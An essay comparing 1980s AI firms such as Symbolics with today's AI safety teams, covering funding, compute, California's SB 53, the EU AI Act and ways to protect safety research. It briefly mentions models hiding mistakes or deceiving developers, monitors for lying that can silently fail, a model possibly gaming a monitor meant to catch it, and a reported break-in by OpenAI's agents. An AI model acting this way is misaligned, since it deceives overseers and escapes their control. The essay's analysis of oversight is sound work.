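The histories of Symbolics, Teknowledge and the other firms do not cover safety teams, so any lesson for those teams is an inference. A safety team sells nothing and depends on managers elsewhere in its company. In that respect it is more like Schlumberger's AI laboratories or Nokia's AI group than Symbolics, which depended on sales to outside customers.

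### How the two periods differ

In the 1980s, AI was the product. Once customers decided that a Sun workstation was good enough, Symbolics had little to sell besides its Lisp machines. A safety team supports a product that people are already buying, so it can lose its managers' interest even when sales are excellent. It can also survive a bad year if customers and regulators expect the company to have a safety team.

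A safety team's value is harder to see than that of the people who maintained XCON at DEC. Wrong orders would soon have reached DEC's factories if that maintenance had stopped, but nothing may go wrong for months after an AI company stops checking whether its models hide their mistakes. The people harmed may also not work for the company or use its products.

Today's companies are also far larger. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly 90 times Symbolics's revenue in its best year, ignoring inflation. A company of that size can afford a safety team even when it is losing money, so a decision to close one would reflect its priorities more than a lack of money.

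The 1980s evidence is strongest on what companies do after sales fall, but safety teams have so far lost people and computing power at companies that were growing. The old cases may suggest what would happen to these teams in a future downturn, though they do not explain reorganisations during a boom.

Safety researchers also have other places to work. Some who left OpenAI in 2024 soon joined Anthropic. Having these alternatives would help less if several AI companies ran short of money at the same time, as Symbolics, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp did in 1987.

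### Who pays, and what they have promised to pay for

Much of the demand for Lisp machines came from DARPA. According to the Good Science Project's history of the purchases, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme negotiated bulk discounts for researchers and made its first purchase, 30 Symbolics 3600s, in March 1984. A safety team depends on one funder even more completely than Symbolics did, because the same company provides its salaries, its chips and its access to unreleased models. This dependence is the 1980s problem that applies most directly to safety teams, though it would matter much less if a team that lost its employer's support could resume similar experiments elsewhere within a few months. The moves to Anthropic show that individuals can do this, but not that a whole team can.

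Symbolics signed ten-year leases just before its sales fell. Graylin and colleagues add that it paid for lavish offices, company cars and above-average salaries, and that the other AI companies they looked at spent the same way. Weinreb calls their description of the spending "absolutely correct". A safety team's employer may have made a similar long-term commitment to pay for data centres. If revenue falls short, those payments continue, and managers will look for costs they can cut quickly, such as staff.

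The same commitments could also help a safety team. In a boom, the team competes with paying customers for computing power, but in a slump, the company might have chips to spare and too little cash for salaries. Those idle chips would be very useful to the team, whereas Symbolics's empty offices were no use to its researchers. The chips would not be idle if the company could cancel its contracts or rent the chips to someone else.

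### Which work survives

Graylin and colleagues say that when money ran short, Symbolics kept spending heavily on research and cut sales and marketing instead. Even so, its investors delayed its cheaper single-chip processor and ended its project with Intel, both of which might have helped the company survive.

The same could happen to a safety team. Suppose a company keeps 40 safety researchers through a bad year but moves 30 of them to testing the next model. It could truthfully announce that it had made no cuts to safety, although long-term research had lost three-quarters of its staff. This is most likely when the people choosing the cuts need savings within a year and cannot judge which projects matter. Anthropic and Google DeepMind moved their interpretability teams towards nearer-term work for research reasons, so such a move does not by itself show that money was the cause. If a company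 short of cash postponed a product but kept paying for safety research that was not due for three years, that would be good evidence against the comparison with the 1980s.

Investors also pressed expert-system firms to sell products, and the firms sold shells that customers could not use without help. Safety research can become a product too. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a careers-advice non-profit, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method has helped developers control models but has also arguably sped up the whole field.

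Commercially useful work can keep a team employed, as it may have done for Schlumberger's researchers. Research that does not improve the company's next model is at risk, especially if it gives the company a reason to delay that model. This worry would look much weaker if a company delayed a valuable release because of a safety team's results and then increased the team's budget.

### Doubt and disloyalty

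At Symbolics, colleagues looked down on people who questioned the company's beliefs about Lisp machines, but the company could still sell computers for years. The same attitude would do more damage in a safety team, because a team that cannot question its employer's models is failing at its main job.

Nobody has to threaten employees for this to happen. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that the influence of colleagues at an AI company could change a person's views. The guide also mentions "golden handcuffs", pay so high that people stay longer than they think they should. 80,000 Hours considers a complete reversal of someone's views unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks.

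The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Korbak and colleagues worry that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak, but they also write that, until then, staff could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. They mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition Pacing the Frontier. There is no record of anything similar at Symbolics. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denies punishing anyone for being outspoken. Anonymous staff surveys from before and after the dismissals would be better evidence than either side's statements.

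### Code and the people who understand it

For years, Symbolics let customers read and change its operating system's source code. Graylin and colleagues report that, according to Noftsker, the company stopped when it became clear that Texas Instruments was reverse-engineering the code. An AI company might likewise publish its safety methods freely, then stop when a rival begins to benefit from them.

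A safety researcher who leaves a company can take most of what they know, but not a monitor connected to the company's own software, the records of thousands of experiments, or the models themselves. Contracts may restrict the ideas too. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post arguing against taking jobs at AI companies, warns that staff who develop important safety insights may be under a strict agreement not to take them elsewhere. One test is whether outsiders can repeat a company's result on a freely available model, using only what the company has published. If they usually can, safety research is much less locked in than Genera was.

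Software may stop being useful after its developers leave, even if the company keeps it. Gill found that losing developers was one of the main reasons companies stopped using early expert systems. A monitor that detects lying in one model may need new training data and thresholds for the next, just as XCON needed new rules for new computers. If only two people understand the monitor and both leave, the company may keep running it after it stops working.

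Companies now have AI models that can write and repair complicated code, which they did not have in 1990, so a model might maintain a monitor after its authors have gone. Somebody would still have to check the work, particularly if the monitor was meant to catch that model's own bad behaviour. A company could find out how much losing the authors matters by planting known examples of bad behaviour a year after the authors leave and counting how many the monitor catches.

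### What California requires

The heaviest duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model
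- regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Someone has to do this work, so the law creates some demand for safety staff. But it does not require a safety team, a minimum number of researchers or any amount of computing power. The framework has to describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the company decides what those are and could give the work to product engineers, lawyers and contractors.

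A company could bind itself more tightly by promising a team of 20 in its framework, because breaking that promise would violate SB 53. But it could still change the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tenth of the team's yearly cost at $500,000 a person. The company might worry more about bad publicity than the fine.

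SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. Other employees still have California's general protections for reporting violations of the law.

A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This makes it risky to fire a researcher for contacting the attorney general, but it does little for a researcher whose company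 closes the whole team to save money.

The reporting rules also have gaps. Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The law counts a model's escape from control as a critical incident mainly if it injures or kills someone. Otherwise, the harm generally has to exceed $1 billion, or the model has to deceive its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A company could therefore need a large safety team to investigate an incident that SB 53 did not require it to report.

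*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law lets AI companies design their own risk management because they have much of the relevant expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

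California may strengthen its AI safety rules. A state report announced in 2026 recommends baseline standards, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). For now, the state does not require audits of AI developers or set a safety standard that models must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Moses also expects the federal government to resist any binding requirement.

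Independent testing would probably create more jobs outside the companies than inside them. That could still give safety researchers another possible employer. Michael Chen, one of Singer's co-writers, has already joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

### What the European Union requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from attackers. The article does not mention staff. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify how it works, so companies should check the current text.

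The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to give the people responsible for managing these risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Teams that test models must also get:

- suitable expertise, such as a relevant PhD or three years of directly relevant work
- adequate access to the model, including its internal activity where appropriate and the version with the fewest safeguards
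- enough time, with at least 20 business days suggested for most tests
- adequate staffing, engineering support and computing power.

This comes closer than anything in SB 53 to a duty to keep a safety team. It addresses the chip shortage that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had, at least for teams that test models. But the code does not say how many people or chips are adequate, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as voluntary. A company that does not sign must show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

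Companies also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, though they have to set the level in advance so that they can't relax it just before a release.

The code may create demand for research that measures how well people can follow a model's written reasoning. Signatories have to tell the EU's AI Office about developments that materially change the risks, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder to follow, and they need researchers who can measure that change.

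Neither California nor the EU requires a company to keep a safety team of any particular size. Their rules mainly create demand for testing, documentation and incident response. A company could probably comply with both and still close a group working on problems five years away.

### Should safety researchers work inside AI companies?

If a company can close its safety team at any time, researchers might do better to work elsewhere. The main argument for working inside a company is access. 80,000 Hours says employees may have stronger models, more computing power, and better information and collaborators. They may also influence other companies. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy on when to strengthen its safeguards seems to have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones.

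*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by someone about to join a company's safety team, adds that insiders see how the company develops and releases its models, including the internal politics. That can help them choose research the company might use.

The main argument against working at these companies is that employees may help to build dangerous systems sooner. 80,000 Hours finds this argument powerful, but thinks that much safety research reduces risk overall even if it speeds up AI somewhat. It is unconvinced by the excuse that someone else would take the job anyway. High salaries and rapid hiring suggest that the companies are short of talented people, so each one who joins probably adds to the work that gets done.

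*Several promising software engineers have asked me* is more pessimistic. It says that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people, that the companies spend most of their resources making models more capable, and that one more safety researcher is unlikely to change the outcome.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, considers a harder case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025), in which a company is rushing to build very powerful AI and only about ten of its employees will work seriously on preventing the AI from acting against people's wishes. Shlegeris thinks they could reduce the danger substantially even on a minimal budget. He suggests the larger number of worried people outside should prepare "exportable research", work the ten could pick up and use.

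A commenter in the discussion *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs* replied that Shlegeris far overestimates how much influence and how many resources the ten employees would have. The disagreement is partly about computing power. Finished methods from outside could be very useful to the ten if they can run experiments on the company's best model, but even an excellent method may arrive too late if they have to wait months for chips.

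The 1980s cases complicate the argument from access. Weinreb could leave Symbolics and build another object database because he knew how to do it and could buy ordinary computers. A safety researcher who leaves a company also keeps their knowledge, but immediately loses access to its unreleased models. That access is the best reason to work inside a company and the hardest thing to replace after leaving. Research by outsiders can continue even if the insiders lose their jobs.

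### Measures that could protect the work

The case for most protective measures comes from what happened to software and staff in the 1980s, and nobody appears to have tested these measures on safety teams.

Publishing methods and code probably brings the most benefit for the effort. It takes researchers perhaps a few weeks per project to tidy and explain their code, and what they publish remains available if the team closes. The main drawback for the company is that rivals can use the work too. Some things are too dangerous to publish, such as a way around safeguards against biological weapons. Medley's history suggests that public code needs people who understand it, so a team would do well to get at least one outside group using each important tool.

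An agreement about ownership would be cheaper still, and might need only a few days of lawyers' time. It could list the tools and unpublished results that former members may use if the team closes, though the company would almost certainly exclude its models and anything that could weaken its security. Franz could not safely sell SRI's programs because nobody had settled who owned them, whereas Lenat could continue with Cyc because MCC agreed to license it. The company and the team should sign the agreement while they are on good terms.

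A reserved budget costs more, and its value depends on who controls the money. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power but kept control of the chips. Managers can usually redirect money in the company's own account too, and creditors may claim it in a bankruptcy. Symbolics's unsecured creditors, including some employees, received nothing. A legally separate fund with its own trustees would be safer. It could hold $20 million, about what OpenAI took in every four and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026.

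Outside funding would prevent one company from ending all the work at once. But donors may not want to subsidise a company with billions in revenue, and each new funder will have its own wishes. Cyc's funders at MCC complained about overheads and eventually stopped paying. The money would probably do more good at an independent organisation, which could also hire people if a company closed its safety team. That organisation might worry about their loyalties, though. 80,000 Hours notes that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of former employees who still own shares in an AI company.

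A team could also plan to move together. Levin's group left LMI and Weinreb's left Symbolics already knowing how to work as a team, and both built successful products. The risks are that the company sues, as Teknowledge sued Coherent Thought, or that a manager treats the plan as disloyalty. A university or non-profit could agree in advance, with the company's knowledge, to employ the team if the company closed it. The agreement would cost little until it was used, but the new employer would then have to pay for computing power as well as salaries.

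### An invented budget for a team of 20

Suppose a company closes a team of 20 and an independent fund has $20 million to keep it going. Salaries and benefits cost $500,000 a year per person, or $10 million a year for the team. With no other expenses, the money would last two years.

But the team had been using 1,000 of the company's chips around the clock. Renting that many at $2 per chip per hour would cost $17.5 million a year, more than the salaries. The fund would then last less than nine months. If the company kept paying the salaries and withdrew only the chips, the fund would last about five months longer.

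All these figures are invented, and they leave out offices, data storage and changes in price:

| Chips rented | Yearly cost of chips | Fund pays salaries and chips | Fund pays only for chips |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | $17.5 million | 8.7 months | 13.7 months |
| 250 | $4.4 million | 16.7 months | 4.6 years |
| 0 | $0 | 24 months | No limit |

Renting 250 chips instead of 1,000 from the start nearly doubles the time the fund can support the whole team, to nearly 17 months. If the team rents 1,000 chips for the first six months and then drops to 250, the money runs out after about 11 months.

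Even a much larger fund could not buy access to the company's unreleased models. The team would have to use models that anyone can download or rent, and so choose questions those models can help answer. It would also need to start looking for more money immediately. If its employer had closed it in a general downturn, most other possible funders might be cutting back too, as Coherent Thought's funders did in 1990.
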